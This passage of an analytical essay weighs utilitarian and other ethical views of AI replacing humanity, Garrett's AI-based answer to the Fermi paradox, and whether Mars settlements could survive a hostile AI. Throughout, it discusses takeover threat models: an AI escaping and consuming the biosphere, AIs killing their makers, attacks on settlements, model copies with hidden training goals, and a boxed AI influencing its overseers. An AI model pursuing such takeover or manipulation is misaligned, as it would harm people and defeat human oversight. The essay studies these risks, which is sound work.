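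The critics think that advocates of delay rarely state their preference for humans. *Why They Disagree* gives this some indirect support. Across all the AI topics it studied, speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, a higher share than for any other type of premise. But it also found that disputes about existential risk are mainly about forecasts and causes, so stating those values might not resolve much of the disagreement.

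The critics grant that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay if the AIs would not be conscious, if a badly built AI would cause immense suffering, or if humans would do more than AIs to promote well-being. But they say supporters of delay seldom give evidence for any of these conditions. Without such evidence, they argue, an AI civilisation could as easily turn out better than a human one as worse, so the right response is to suspend judgement.

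A utilitarian who is unsure how good a future led by AIs would be still has to act on some estimate. Let V be the value of a future led by humans, and let k be the fraction of V that a future led by AIs would have on average. A takeover then reduces the value of the future by an average of (1 − k) × V. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the machines' lives would count morally, in which case their future would be 75% as good as the human one, and that a future without such lives is worth nothing. Then k is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, and a takeover destroys an average of 40% of the future's value.

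That is a milder catastrophe than an asteroid, but not by enough to change the conclusion. The argument for delay rests on the claim that the future is so large that a tiny chance of saving it justifies a short wait. If so, saving 40% of it does too. The objection succeeds only if k is very close to 1 or above it. If machines would make better use of the stars than people, k could be above 1, and a utilitarian should want the takeover to happen. If the machines suffered, k could be negative. Nobody has good evidence about the value of k, so the objection doesn't show that utilitarians must oppose delay, only that they need an argument for treating the loss of humanity as the loss of everything.

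### Why the machines' future might be worth little

Yudkowsky and Soares think k is close to zero, though not because they favour humans. If Anyone Builds It says that they care about minds of every kind, including strange ones that run on transistors, and that humanity should build superintelligence one day. But they think a superintelligence built in a hurry probably wouldn't share these values, which they call cosmopolitan. They argue that most possible minds have no wish to see other kinds of mind flourish. A powerful machine without that wish would take the resources that others, including any young alien civilisations in its path, would need. People who want a varied universe therefore have a reason not to give such a machine control of it.

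Soares makes the point in a 2023 parable about AI engineers. One says the AI surely won't be obsessed with a single thing. Another replies that humans would look just as obsessed to a machine that wanted only titanium cubes, since they would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilisations and never spare one for cubes. The first engineer then hopes that the AI's values will at least be complex. The AI escapes, burns up the biosphere, strips the stars, and uses the energy to fill galaxies with puppets that act out scenes satisfying some drive left over from its training. The performances are complex, since the puppets never repeat themselves. But nobody is there to watch them, because the AI never had feelings and has long since taken its own mind apart to save resources.

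The parable is a strong objection to valuing complexity for its own sake. The puppets use huge amounts of energy, and they could also have great logical depth if no simpler process than running the shows could produce them. The parable is much weaker as a forecast, because developers train an AI on an enormous amount of human writing rather than picking one at random from all possible minds. Defenders of the utilitarian objection expect this training to pass on some human concerns. MIRI's point that good behaviour in training can hide many different goals is a good reason to doubt that an AI would share human values, but a weaker reason to think that its future would contain nothing worthwhile.

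### Whether the machines would be conscious

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious. Many effective altruists are functionalists, who think consciousness depends on the computations a system carries out and not on what it is made of. If they are right, machines can be conscious, but not every very capable machine would have to be. There may be many ways to compute a good plan, and perhaps only some of them involve experience.

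Some utilitarians count satisfied preferences rather than pleasant experiences, which seems to make the third premise easier to defend. Anyone who fears that an AI will pursue its goals against human resistance already accepts that it has preferences of some sort. But a chess program also pursues victory, and a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, yet hardly anybody thinks we wrong a thermostat by preventing it from doing so. An AI could be dangerous because it pursues a result so effectively, even if there is no one for whom that result is good.

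Even if the first successors were conscious, their descendants might not be. The AI in Soares's parable gets rid of minds because simpler machinery makes more puppet shows. Competition between machines could have the same effect if conscious machines took more resources to do the same work. A society of conscious machines would then have to protect consciousness deliberately and be able to tell when it was disappearing. People have no agreed way to tell whether the machines they build now are conscious.

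### Going extinct and being extinct

So far the argument has been mostly about what comes after humanity. Philosophers who study human extinction distinguish this state of being extinct from the process of going extinct, much as being dead differs from dying. The process may involve terror, pain and early death.

According to equivalence views, human extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. Suppose a superintelligence persuaded everyone, with good arguments and no pressure, not to have children. The last people would die of old age, and on an equivalence view nothing terrible would have happened. If it instead killed eight billion people, that would be the worst event in history because of what it did to them. Knowing that no one would come after them might make it worse still, since people often cope with disasters by reminding themselves that life will go on.

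Further-loss views count both the harm people suffer as humanity goes extinct and what is lost once humanity is gone. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only the death of everyone destroys the whole human future. Utilitarians usually have the loss of future happiness in mind, but the loss could also include art, friendship, unfinished work in science, and the memory of people who have already died.

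A third group, the pro-extinctionists, think the world would be better without humans, because of the suffering in human lives or the damage people do to nature. Most of them still condemn killing anyone to bring about extinction.

The utilitarian objection to delay applies only to the further losses from extinction, beyond the deaths of people alive now. Conscious machine successors might make up for the lost happiness, and they could finish humanity's scientific work. It is much less certain that they would keep up friendship or care about people who died long before them. But their happiness, however great, would not answer the objection that a takeover would kill people alive now. Equivalence views and person-affecting views therefore give a reason to prevent a lethal takeover whatever the machines would be like. This reason is narrower than many advocates of delay would want, because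 it gives no weight to the billions of years that might have followed.

Some people who reply to the objection also claim that we owe something to the species itself. On this view, each generation inherits obligations to the next and has no right to hand the future over to machines. One thought experiment counts against giving this claim much weight. In the first scenario, everyone alive gets a hundred wonderful years and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the planet. In the second, everyone gets two brutal years and a painful death, and then new humans carry on. Many people would probably choose the first, although it ends the species. But the first is so much better for everyone now alive that people could choose it and still think the species matters to some degree. The example also leaves out the rest of nature. An AI that used up the biosphere would destroy every other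 species along with ours, and people can object to that without preferring humans.

Definitions can hide these disagreements. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" also covers more than our species. Two people can therefore agree that preventing human extinction is a priority but disagree about whether to build machine successors.

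### Two futures that use the same energy

An example with invented numbers shows how far the positions differ. In two possible futures, AI has killed everyone in exactly the same way, and the machines then use 2 × 10^19 watts to run 2 × 10^17 kg of hardware. That is about a million times the power humanity uses today. The energy rate density is 100 J/s/kg, twice the figure for human society.

In the first future, the hardware runs conscious minds that are all different and enjoy their lives. There is enough power for 10^18 (a billion billion) of them at 20 watts each, about what a human brain uses. In the second, every piece of hardware repeats the same short calculation forever, and nothing feels anything.

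| Position | Varied conscious minds | One repeated process |
|---|---|---|
| Energy rate density | 100 J/s/kg | 100 J/s/kg |
| Logical depth | Very high, because there is no quick way to compute so many different histories | Low, because a program can run the calculation once and copy the result |
| Successor view, if consciousness is what counts | Life's work continues | Life's work has ended |
| Total utilitarianism | Enormous value | No value |
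| Cosmopolitan view of Yudkowsky and Soares | A great crime, followed by something worthwhile | A great crime, followed by a wasteland |
| Equivalence view | As bad as the killing | As bad as the killing |
| Further-loss view | Successors make good some of what was lost | Nothing makes good what was lost |
| Pro-extinctionism | Depends on whether its objection is to humans or to suffering in general | Better than humanity's survival, apart from the killing |

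The equivalence view is the only ethical position here that doesn't distinguish between the two futures, because it counts only what happened to people. Energy rate density also fails to distinguish them, for the worse reason that it doesn't measure minds at all. Logical depth ranks the first future higher, but it would rank Soares's puppets higher too.

A utilitarian would judge differently if the repeated process were conscious and pleasant. On the simplest way of adding up well-being, a billion billion copies of one very happy moment could be worth at least as much as all the varied lives. Someone who finds this absurd values variety as well as happiness, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, and so has departed from total utilitarianism.

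Developers currently have no reliable way to tell which of these futures a superintelligence would be likely to produce, and they would need to know before switching one on. This should worry supporters of the successor view at least as much as people who want humanity to survive, because the successor view depends on the machines being worthy replacements. The uncertainty gives both groups a reason to wait until researchers understand machine minds better, but not a reason to wait for settlements in space, since a colony on Mars wouldn't help anyone work out which machines are conscious.

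## What the absence of visible civilisations can show

If machines elsewhere had replaced their makers and spread among the stars, astronomers might be able to see the results. So far they have found no sign of any civilisation, biological or mechanical. Garrett attributes this to AI destroying technical civilisations within a century or two of their learning to use radio. But many other histories would also leave no visible signs, and an AI that outlived its makers might be easier to detect than they were.

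### Fermi's question and the Great Filter

The puzzle goes back to a lunch at the Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1950. According to Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the physicist Enrico Fermi was walking to lunch with three colleagues when one of them mentioned a cartoon about aliens stealing New York's public trash cans. During the meal Fermi suddenly returned to the subject and asked the question people usually quote as "Where are they?"

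The absence of visible civilisations is hard to explain because the Galaxy is about ten billion years old and crossing it takes far less time. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts Michael Hart's 1975 calculation that a civilisation whose probes moved at a tenth of the speed of light could send them throughout the Galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years. A head start of only 0.1% of the Galaxy's age would give a civilisation ten million years to do this.

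In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson turned this into an argument about humanity's future. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the universe: a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the present human stage, and expansion through space. Scientists have plausible explanations that make each step look fairly likely. But no civilisation seems to have completed the sequence, so at least one step must be much less likely than it looks. Hanson called the unlikely step or steps the Great Filter.

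Humanity has already been lucky if the filter lies in the past, but will almost certainly fail to spread if it lies ahead. Hanson thinks evidence of alien life would probably be bad news, because the easier it is to reach our stage, the more of the filter must come after it.

When we look back on steps that succeeded on Earth, we can't tell a hard one from a nearly impossible one by how long it took. Life appeared within roughly the first half-billion years, but that doesn't show that it starts easily. Hanson shows why with the example of a burglar who has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so nearly every burglar runs out of time. Among the rare ones who succeed, the last two locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, although one is ten times harder than the other.

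### Garrett's calculation

Garrett starts from the assumption that other technical civilisations do arise in the Galaxy, which places the filter ahead of them. He then uses the Drake equation, a standard way of estimating N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are transmitting radio at any one time. It multiplies seven factors, which fall into three groups:

- The astronomical factors give the number of planets suitable for life that form in the Galaxy each year. Garrett uses 0.1.
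- The biological factors give the fraction of those planets on which life starts, becomes intelligent and develops advanced technology. He uses 0.1 here too.
- L is the number of years for which such a civilisation goes on transmitting.

So N is about 0.1 × 0.1 × L, or 0.01 L. Garrett estimates that if AI ends civilisations before they can settle other planets, L is 100 to 200 years, which makes N one or two. With so few civilisations in the whole Galaxy, it would be no surprise that radio searches have found none.

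Garrett claims only that his figures are consistent with the silence. That is a low bar, because the value of L comes from his hypothesis about AI and not from any observation. Other inputs give the same N:

| Suitable planets formed per year | Fraction that produce technology | L | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 100 years | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 years | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 in a million | 10 million years | 1 |
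| 0.1 | 1 in a billion | 10 billion years | 1 |

Even if we knew that N was 1, we couldn't tell which row was true. Garrett acknowledges that his biological figure is highly optimistic and that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If only one suitable planet in a trillion produced technology, N would be far below 1 even if every civilisation lasted ten billion years.

Radio searches don't show that N is as low as 1 either. Garrett points out that today's telescopes cover very little of the sky at once and would have difficulty detecting ordinary radio leakage like ours, even from nearby stars. If civilisations last a million years and his other inputs stay the same, N is 10,000. In a galaxy of 300 billion stars, that is one civilisation for every 30 million stars, so a search of 1,000 stars would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of including one. Such a search can hardly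 distinguish a lifetime of 200 years from one of a million.

Even good evidence that L was short would not identify the cause. War or disease could end a civilisation without AI being involved, and a civilisation that switched from radio to cables would fall silent without dying out. When Garrett's paper appeared, Centauri Dreams remarked that many scenarios could limit a society's ability to communicate.

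### How uncertain the inputs are

Each row of the table treats the inputs as known numbers, although nobody knows the biological ones to within many orders of magnitude. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates the problem with a toy example. The chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 10^-43. But drawing each factor at random, and repeating this many times, gives an empty galaxy in about 21% of cases, because a few low factors are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

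They then did the same with their best estimates of what scientists know. How often life begins was by far the most uncertain factor, spanning 200 orders of magnitude or more, because nobody knows how the chemistry got started. The average value of N was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. There was a 52% chance that N was below 1, in which case we are probably alone in the Galaxy and the absence of visible civilisations needs no special explanation.

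The silence makes it more likely that we are alone, but how much more depends on what one counts as evidence. A failed search of 1,000 stars raises the probability from 52% to only 53%, while the absence of any interstellar civilisation in our part of the Galaxy raises it to 99.6%. In every version they tried, the median estimate of how often life begins fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median estimate of how long civilisations last fell by about half at most. They conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether humanity will soon go extinct.

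A smaller calculation, with invented numbers, shows why they and Hanson can sound so different. Suppose technological life is either rare or common, and civilisations either all die young or mostly last and spread. Before looking at the sky, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that civilisations die young, whether life is rare or common. An empty sky rules out the case in which life is common and civilisations last. If this person was 90% sure that life is common, the chance that civilisations die young rises to 91%. If they were 90% sure that life is rare, it rises only to 53%. Hanson's warning should therefore alarm people much more if they are confident that technological life is common than if they are confident that it is rare.

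Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion would fail if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that a civilisation becomes detectable also turned out to be wildly uncertain. The most direct way to narrow the uncertainty about the past steps would be to find life on Mars that had started independently of life on Earth. That would be a wonderful discovery, but it would also raise the probability that something stops civilisations later on.

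### An AI that outlived its makers could be seen

Garrett's hypothesis explains the silence only if AI destroys the civilisations that build it and also fails to spread, because a galaxy full of machines would not be empty. Some of the people who consider AI most dangerous have long raised this problem, and argue that the possibility of superintelligence makes the silence harder to explain.

Garrett grants that a machine civilisation could spread throughout the Galaxy even if the journeys were long and harsh. Centauri Dreams adds that such a civilisation could last for billions of years. If it kept transmitting, the arrival of AI would lengthen L.

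His own inputs imply that the destruction would have to be almost perfectly reliable. If 0.1 suitable planets form each year and a tenth of them produce technology, a new technical civilisation arises in the Galaxy every century, or 50 million over five billion years. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of leaving behind machines that spread, about 50 would have done so. Even a 50% chance that none did would require the chance for each to be below about one in 70 million. Sandberg and colleagues say of all such explanations that a mechanism that destroyed only 99% of civilisations would do little to resolve the paradox.

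Lower estimates for the biological inputs would remove this difficulty, but they would also make the hypothesis unnecessary. If one suitable planet in ten billion produced technology, we should expect 0.05 civilisations over the same five billion years, so we could explain why we see none without assuming that anything destroyed them. Defenders of the AI explanation who keep Garrett's inputs have to explain why we never see the machines, and they have three possible answers.

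#### The machines die too

The war that Garrett describes could destroy both people and machines, but would probably leave some survivors, who could rebuild and try again. A superintelligence that killed its makers would probably outlast them.

A better version of this answer assumes weaker AI. Garrett argues that AI advances faster than spaceflight because it is mainly a problem of computation, whereas spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and a hostile environment. The same reasoning could apply to factories. If software always improves faster than heavy industry, civilisations might regularly acquire AI that can destroy them long before they have machines that can run an economy alone, so the AI would not outlast them.

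This could plausibly happen to many civilisations, but it is much harder to believe that it happened to all 50 million and none recovered. If it did, the filter would be weaker AI, not superintelligence.

#### The machines stay at home

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in May 2026 that AI might make civilisations lose interest in the Galaxy. According to his argument, as reported by Ivliev (2026) in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, civilisations hand more and more large decisions to AI as they become too complicated for their members to manage. If the motives for expanding through the Galaxy are mainly irrational, a rational AI will reject the project. Universe Today reports that Popov expects AI to reject romance, conquest and prestige as motives.

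Martin Rees and Mario Livio reach a similar conclusion from biology. In a 2024 article quoted in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, they write that evolution after humans will not involve natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". That may be true of a single machine that never copies itself. But once machines copy themselves and the copies differ, those that spread will come to outnumber those that don't. Hanson makes this point about life in general. He thinks a few willing colonists are enough for life to spread, even if everyone else would rather stay at home.

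Popov also assumes there is no sensible reason to expand. Ivliev replies that a rational machine would want backups. He compares p × V with c, where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys a civilisation living in one place, V is the value it puts on its own survival, and c is the value of the resources needed to send out small probes. Since c is tiny for an advanced civilisation, almost any concern for survival makes the probes worthwhile. Ellery (2025) adds, in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, that stars burn out, so anything that wants to outlast its star will eventually have to move.

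Ivliev's formula leaves out the risk that a distant copy of an AI might become its rival, which could matter a great deal to the AI. An AI a hundred light-years from its probe would wait two hundred years for an answer to any question, so it could hardly supervise the probe. Ivliev proposes limiting how far the probes can copy themselves, but an AI that cared only about its own safety might still prefer to send none.

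Some machines might well stay at home, but this explanation works only if nearly all of them do, including those that killed their makers to gain resources or prevent interference. An AI with those motives would have more reason than most to control its surroundings.

Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, suggests that civilisations may expand for a while and then lose interest. He shows that the Galaxy could then hold a stable population of expanding civilisations without filling up. This suggestion is more modest because it doesn't require every civilisation to refuse to expand from the start, but those that did expand would still have to stop before they reached us, or leave nothing here that we would notice.

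#### The machines spread quietly

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) proposes that AI is everywhere and takes no notice of us. In its simulations, AI usually predominates in the galaxy because it spreads far faster than the beings who made it. On meeting unrelated biological life, the AI would probably see neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore it or study it. The paper calls this part of its argument speculative at best. Such indifference might explain why nobody has contacted us, but not why we see no sign of AI. Machines throughout the Galaxy would need energy and materials, and would have to use them without leaving any mark that we have recognised.

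Ivliev works out what a quiet expansion might involve. A 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a large nuclear power station produces in half a day. In practice, launching it would take more energy than that, as would slowing it down on arrival, but an advanced civilisation could easily supply it. There are around 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years, so one probe a year would cover them all in 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. Small machines that spent most of their time dormant would be almost impossible to see from another star.

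This answers part of the objection. Astronomers who find no giant structures around other stars can rule out only civilisations that build them. But Ivliev thinks that if even one old civilisation within reach had developed self-sustaining industry in space, some of its probes should be in or near the Solar System. Since nobody has found any, he infers that there was probably no such civilisation. He therefore places the filter before self-sustaining space industry, a stage he guesses humanity could reach in 50 to 200 years. AI could be what stops civilisations from getting there, but so could any other failure, including life never beginning.

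### What searches have covered

The absence of probes is stronger evidence the more thoroughly people have looked for them. Searches for large structures have been fairly thorough. Ellery reviews several that used infrared satellites to look for Dyson spheres, which are swarms of solar collectors built around a star to capture most of its light. Such a swarm would glow with waste heat. The searches found no Dyson spheres, although dust around young and dying stars can look similar. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight.

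Ellery calls the Solar System a neglected part of the search for alien intelligence. He thinks that even if probes had mined the asteroids, we would struggle to distinguish the results from those of natural processes. He suggests looking on the Moon, where a probe might have built nuclear reactors from local rock. Old reactors would leave unusual ratios of isotopes, which could last much longer than the machinery. Until somebody has made searches like these, we have found no alien probes partly because we haven't looked. This weakens Ivliev's inference, and quiet machines may still exist.

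### Why fast expanders would be hard to see

There may also be loud civilisations that we can't see yet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines loud aliens as those that expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy. Quiet aliens lack at least one of these traits. The definition depends only on behaviour, so an AI that killed its makers and filled its part of the universe would count as loud.

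If life has to get through several very hard steps, most civilisations should arise much later in the universe's history than ours did, especially if planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable. Loud aliens would explain why we are early, because once they have filled the universe, no empty region is left where a new civilisation could arise. From this, the model estimates that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

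We could fail to see something so enormous because fast expanders arrive soon after their light does. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that starts a billion light-years away and spreads at 90% of the speed of light would reach us only about 110 million years after we could first have seen it. At 10% of the speed of light, it would be visible for nine billion years before it arrived. Anyone still able to look at the sky lives somewhere the expanders haven't reached, and if the expanders are fast enough, their light hasn't reached most of those places either. The model therefore implies that loud aliens, if there are any, spread at more than half the speed of light.

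This partly defends the idea that AI commonly replaces its makers, because it may have done so many times in distant galaxies without our being able to see it. But the defence doesn't apply to our own Galaxy, which is only about 100,000 light-years across. Fast expanders that started here even a million years ago would have arrived by now. Garrett therefore needs an explanation other than distance for why we see none of the 50 million civilisations that his inputs imply for this Galaxy.

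The model also suggests that quiet civilisations rarely become loud if there are others in our Galaxy. On its middle assumptions, we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our Galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every loud one. For us to expect one to be active now, the ratio would have to be over ten million if each quiet civilisation lasts a million years. The required ratio is inversely proportional to lifetime, so for Garrett's 200 years it would be about 50 billion. Someone who believes that a civilisation like ours is transmitting in the Galaxy today, and that such civilisations last only 200 years, should therefore think humanity has about a one in 50 billion chance of ever becoming loud.

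Hanson and colleagues call their model plausibly oversimplified, and one of its main inputs, the number of hard steps, comes from Earth's history alone. They also note that the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence that philosophers dispute, favours the pessimistic answer. Under this rule, our existence makes theories with more civilisations like ours more probable, which raises the estimated number of quiet civilisations for each loud one.

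### What each answer would mean for delay

Garrett treats the silence as a reason to regulate AI and hurry into space, and Hanson thinks a filter ahead would justify expensive precautions. But a filter that no civilisation has ever passed would also be a reason to doubt that precautions work. Among 50 million civilisations, some would presumably have been more careful than we are. They could have noticed the same silence, worried about AI and settled other planets first. If this had worked for even one in a million of them, about 50 would have spread through the Galaxy. Garrett's hypothesis therefore implies either that civilisations almost never delay AI for long enough, or that settling other planets doesn't save them.

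The delay proposal has better prospects if life is rare and the filter lies behind us. In that case, the absence of visible civilisations is not evidence of how dangerous AI will be, and people have to judge the danger from what they know about AI. But there would be more to lose, because if we are alone in the observable universe, no other civilisation there could carry on if a catastrophe ended ours. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in it at between 39% and 85% after accounting for the lack of visible civilisations.

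## Whether settlements and refuges would survive a hostile AI

If humanity is alone, a settlement beyond Earth would be very valuable, provided that whatever ended life on Earth didn't also end it there. That condition is harder to meet for AI than for an asteroid. Anders Sandberg points out in *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, published by Practical Ethics, that people can aim the threats they create and design them to get around other people's precautions.

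### Correlated risk

If Earth and a settlement on Mars each face an independent 10% risk of destruction, the chance of losing both is 10% of 10%, or 1%. But suppose the only danger is an AI catastrophe with a 10% chance of ending intelligent life on Earth, and that a catastrophe that did so would have a 90% chance of ending intelligent life on Mars too. The chance of losing both is then 10% × 0.9, or 9%. The settlement cuts the risk of losing everything from 10% to 1% in the first case, but only to 9% in the second.

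Risk is correlated when one cause can strike several places, so having more places protects less than it seems to. Suppose p is the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends intelligent life on Earth, and c is the chance that such a catastrophe also ends it in the settlements (0.9 in the example). The settlements then lower the chance of losing everything from p to p × c, a reduction of p × (1 − c).

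How much a settlement would help depends heavily on c. In October 2024 Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, though he didn't say that going bad meant extinction (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). If it did, a settlement would lower the chance of losing everything by 1 to 2 percentage points with c at 0.9, and by 8 to 16 points with c at 0.2.

More settlements help only if their fates are partly independent. If the catastrophe has an independent 0.9 chance of reaching each of ten settlements, c falls to about 0.35, the chance that it reaches all ten. But if their survival depends on a single fact, such as whether the AI cares about places beyond Earth, the catastrophe will tend to reach all of them or none, and c stays at 0.9 however many there are.

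Sandberg says that a second world at least halves the total risk to humanity, assuming each world faces the same yearly risk. If the risks are independent, this holds for a century or two, but not indefinitely. With a 0.1% risk per year on each world, the chance of losing a given world within a thousand years is 63% and the chance of losing both is 40%, a reduction of little more than a third. The average time until both are gone is 1,500 years, against 1,000 for a single world. If survivors could resettle a dead world in an average of 100 years, the average time until both are gone would rise to about 6,500 years. Much of the long-term benefit therefore depends on a settlement being strong enough to send people back to Earth.

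### Garrett's case for redundancy

Garrett notes that the AI disasters he describes assume people and machines share one limited space. He argues that the threats become less severe once people live on several widely separated worlds, because no single failure would kill everybody and each world could find its own ways of surviving. If an AI turned against people on one world, people on the others could learn from the failure.

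This is a good argument about disasters that stay where they start. Settlers who saw automated weapons cause a nuclear war on Earth would have time to act on what they learned, but they might have very little time if a superintelligence took over Earth. Garrett himself suggests that AI could be part of the tiny probes that engineers hope to send to Proxima Centauri, possibly before the end of the century, and Mars is far easier to reach than another star.

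Garrett also proposes using outposts as isolated test beds, where people could study advanced AI without immediately putting all of humanity at risk. How safe this is depends on c in the other direction, the chance that an AI which destroys the outpost then destroys Earth. Suppose all dangerous tests move from Earth to an outpost, where they have a 10% chance of ending in disaster. If c is 0.9 in this direction too, the chance of losing both worlds is 9%, hardly better than running the tests on Earth.

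The risk is greater if both worlds build superintelligence. Suppose each has a separate 10% chance of creating one that destroys it, and that any such AI has a chance c of also destroying the other world. Humanity loses both worlds if both projects fail (1%), or if exactly one fails (18%) and its AI destroys the other world too, so the total risk is 1% + 18% × c. If c is 0.9, this is about 17%, compared with 10% for a single world with one project. As long as both worlds have the same chance of failure, the second world reduces the risk of losing everything only if c is below 0.5, whatever that chance is. A settlement that is free to run its own AI programme could therefore make extinction more likely.

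An outpost would be a better place to test an AI if nobody lived there and it had no powerful transmitter. But researchers would still need signals carrying the results, and an AI capable enough to be worth isolating might be able to influence the people who read those results.

### Hassabis's objection

The best-known objection to Mars as a refuge from AI comes from a 2012 conversation between Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. According to Gizmodo Australia's retelling of a New York Times account, Hassabis was touring SpaceX and hoped Musk would invest in his company. Musk said that settling Mars would let people escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them. Musk reportedly had no answer, and he invested in DeepMind soon afterwards.

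Fox News, drawing on Business Insider, gives a slightly different version in which Hassabis warned about AI accompanying the settlers. Both are retellings from about a decade later or more, so their exact wording is unreliable. The difference still matters because distance could help only against an AI that had to follow people to Mars and get into their settlement. One that travelled with them would already be running their equipment.

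### What distance can stop

On 25 July 2026, according to Basenor's *Musk on Mars*, Musk wrote that the fall of Rome and Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels had convinced him that consciousness must spread beyond Earth to avoid a dark age that might never end. That month he also made his argument about the six-month journey and the 4 to 20 light-minutes between Earth and Mars. As quoted in the Russian report of his post, he claimed only that an AI attack could potentially be prevented, and granted that a Martian civilisation would not remove every risk. Whether his claim holds depends on the kind of attack.

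#### Attacks by signal

The delay does hamper an attacker who has to steer the attack from Earth. Someone who breaks into a computer by hand tries something, looks at the response and tries again. If an intrusion needs 200 of these exchanges, the signals would spend less than a minute in transit between computers on Earth. Each exchange with Mars takes 8 to 40 minutes, so the same intrusion would take between about 27 hours and five and a half days. An alert settlement could use that time to find the intruder and switch off its own receivers.

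But an attacker can send a program that needs no instructions, so the distance to Earth would not slow it down once it was running on Mars. Softwarephysics (2025), a personal blog that imagines robots building a civilisation on Mars, points out that the signal delay would force the robots to act autonomously. Hostile software would have to do the same, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at writing software that can.

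Limiting the capacity of the radio link might protect the settlement better than its distance from Earth. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous AI takes up a terabyte and the link carries 100 million bits per second. Sending a complete copy would take about 22 hours, and the light delay would add at most 20 minutes. If the settlement accepted only short text messages from Earth, sending the same copy would take years, and someone would have to be persuaded to assemble and run it. The same rule would work just as well for a bunker on Earth.

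It would also be hard to live with, because settlers who rely on Earth for software repairs, medical advice and designs for spare parts need a link that carries a lot of data. They also need to trust what comes through it, and an attack would probably arrive in something they had asked for.

#### Attacks by ship

The six-month journey is better protection than the light delay, because a disease that causes symptoms within six months would be noticed before the ship arrived. The settlement would still have to refuse the passengers, who might have no way of getting home. The quarantine would fail if somebody had designed the disease to stay hidden for longer than the voyage, or if it survived in cargo.

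Weapons and robots would also take months to reach Mars, unless the attacker had much faster rockets. The cheapest launch opportunities come about every two years, so an attacker limited to those could need up to two and a half years to get hardware there. The long warning would help only if the settlers could use it to protect themselves, and one commenter on the Practical Ethics post doubts they could. The commenter argues that anyone able to kill everyone on Earth, including people in bunkers and submarines, would find a Mars colony trivial to destroy, because sending a few more warheads there would not cost much more than using them on Earth. This may underrate the difficulty of interplanetary war, but settlers would be easy to kill because they would live in pressurised buildings.

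Sandberg accepts that a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave one world alone. He thinks dispersion would still give people more time to respond and a better chance of survival, especially since settling Mars would probably lead to settlements elsewhere in the solar system. This is plausible for the first months or years. But a superintelligence that controlled Earth's industry could wait, and its lead over the settlers would probably grow every year.

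### AI that is already there

A settlement may have to depend on AI from the start. Fox News describes a study in which an "AI chemist" made catalysts for producing oxygen from Martian ores, with no human intervention. Such a system is far from superintelligent and would itself pose little danger to settlers, but anything that took control of it could stop their air supply.

The signal delay makes this dependence worse. An engineer on Earth can't fix a failing air pump on Mars in time, so someone or something on Mars has to diagnose the fault, and a few thousand settlers would not include an expert on everything. The more expertise they lack, the more capable their local AI has to be. If it is a copy of a model used on Earth, both copies would share any hidden goals the model acquired in training, and both might turn against people without communicating with each other.

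Musk's business plans could also put powerful AI in space before many people live there. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Elon Musk*, he predicted that within 36 months space would be the cheapest place to put AI. He is preparing a constellation called Starmind to run AI in orbit, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk veut créer une "sauvegarde" du savoir humain sur la Lune*, although some experts doubt its schedule and feasibility. Earth orbit is a long way from Mars, but an industry that builds, powers and maintains AI in space would give a hostile system much of the equipment it needed to go further.

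Settlers could reduce the danger by using simple computers, writing their own software and keeping manual controls for the air and water. These precautions would make an already difficult settlement harder to build, and settlers would see no benefit from them in an ordinary year.

### Estimates of c

Nobody has data on c, so any figure is a judgement. It helps to separate a settlement's two ways of dying. Let a be the chance that the catastrophe itself reaches the settlement and destroys it, and d the chance that the settlement would otherwise die because supplies from Earth stop. Then

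c = a + (1 − a) × d.

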